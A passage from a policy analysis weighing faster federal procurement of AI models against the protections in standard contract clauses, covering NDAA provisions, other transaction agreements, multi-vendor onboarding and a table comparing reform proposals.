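Supporters of the opposite program think the government's main problem is slowness, and the administration has largely adopted their program. Hegseth declared in his January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins". NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, gave the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors".

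Congress has supported much of this. The 2026 defense act lets companies new to defense work cite their commercial contracts as evidence of past performance and reduces their other compliance burdens, according to Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. For 2027, the House version would limit the clauses that apply to commercial products and speed up the commercial buying reforms Congress ordered a year earlier. It would also make performance, speed and fit with military needs the criteria for prototype OTs. Under the House version, portfolio acquisition executives, the senior officials who oversee groups of related programs, could move up to 10% of their research and testing budgets into procurement to help successful prototypes reach production. The Senate committee wants to withhold travel money until the Pentagon reports on its progress in software buying, including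 its use of OTs and commercial solutions openings as the default. According to Field, both chambers worry that officials aren't using the freedom they already have.

Supporters of faster buying have several good arguments, the simplest being that a slow purchase delivers an old model. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that at the current pace agencies "are no longer purchasing innovation". Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't fit AI. An agency that runs an outdated model gets less accurate answers and perhaps weaker safeguards, so delay can also reduce safety.

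Fewer rules may also bring in more companies. Rules meant to protect competition reduce it if accounting requirements, delays or worries over intellectual property keep a strong developer away. Howell and colleagues' finding that open competitions attracted newcomers supports this, but they studied an Air Force change that widened what companies could propose, and didn't test the effect of removing contract clauses.

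Studies of ordinary contracts offer more support for trusting buyers' judgment than opponents usually admit. Carril and colleagues found that officials with more freedom over whom to invite got better performance on complex work, and Kang and Miller found that having few bidders can be a reasonable outcome. But those results come from officials who know their suppliers or can bargain with them, and an agency that can't judge a model benefits less from that freedom.

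Buying quickly can reduce dependence on one supplier. If the Pentagon had brought three models onto its classified networks a year earlier, the dispute with Anthropic would have been much less disruptive. This is the best argument for the instruction to bring on several vendors quickly, and supporters of Warren's bill could accept it.

It is much less clear that procurement clauses cause the delay. OpenAI won its Pentagon award 46 days after CDAO opened its call, but ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than 14 months after the award, following months of security testing. OTs already carry few standard clauses, and cutting more would speed up the award without shortening the much longer wait for deployment. The case for simpler rules is stronger for civilian agencies, although they can already order existing models from the catalogue.

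Opponents of removing standard clauses mostly worry about losing the protections in them, since an official in a hurry may not notice what is missing until something fails. Supporters reply that a long list of standard clauses, most of them written for other products, doesn't protect anyone either. The state contracts that Kim and Kesari studied were full of boilerplate and had little on AI. A short set of terms on testing, data and updates would answer both complaints, and section 1513 of the 2026 act could produce one for security. It requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI contractors while weighing the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed unless Congress keeps asking how it weighed the two.

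### Which proposals reach which problem?

A dash means that the proposal wouldn't affect the problem directly. Several entries depend on wording that Congress could still change.

| Proposal | Testing | Transparency | Limits on use | Lock-in | Would it reach OTs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren–Schmitt bill, and section 1637 of the Senate's 2027 bill | – | – | Only on vendors' use of government data | Yes, through data rights and the ability to move | Unclear, because it depends on "procurement" |
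| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Reports of failures, but no test | To the Pentagon, not the public | – | – | Probably, if ceilings count |
| Senate section 817, public reporting | – | Yes, for basic facts | – | – | Yes, it is about OTs |
| Senate rules on autonomous weapons and military AI | Yes | Records and a failure repository | Yes | – | Yes, because they apply to the system |
| Assessment framework in the 2026 act | Yes, from 2027 | Briefings to Congress | – | – | Yes, for major systems in use |
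| GAO's recommendations | Indirectly | Between agencies | – | Indirectly | Yes |
| Independent test before award or renewal | Yes | Only if agencies publish results | – | A little, by making models easier to compare | Only if the rule names them |
| Portability terms | – | – | Only on vendors' use of government data | Yes | Only if officials negotiate them |
| House default on government purpose rights | – | – | – | Yes | Possibly, through "other agreement" |
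| Rapid onboarding of several vendors | Could shorten it | – | – | Yes, if staff can switch | Yes |
| House criteria for prototype OTs | Performance becomes a criterion | – | – | – | Yes, it is about OTs |
| Fewer clauses for commercial products | Could remove some protection | Could reduce it | Could leave more to the vendor's own terms | Could remove some protection | No, OTs already lack most of these clauses |
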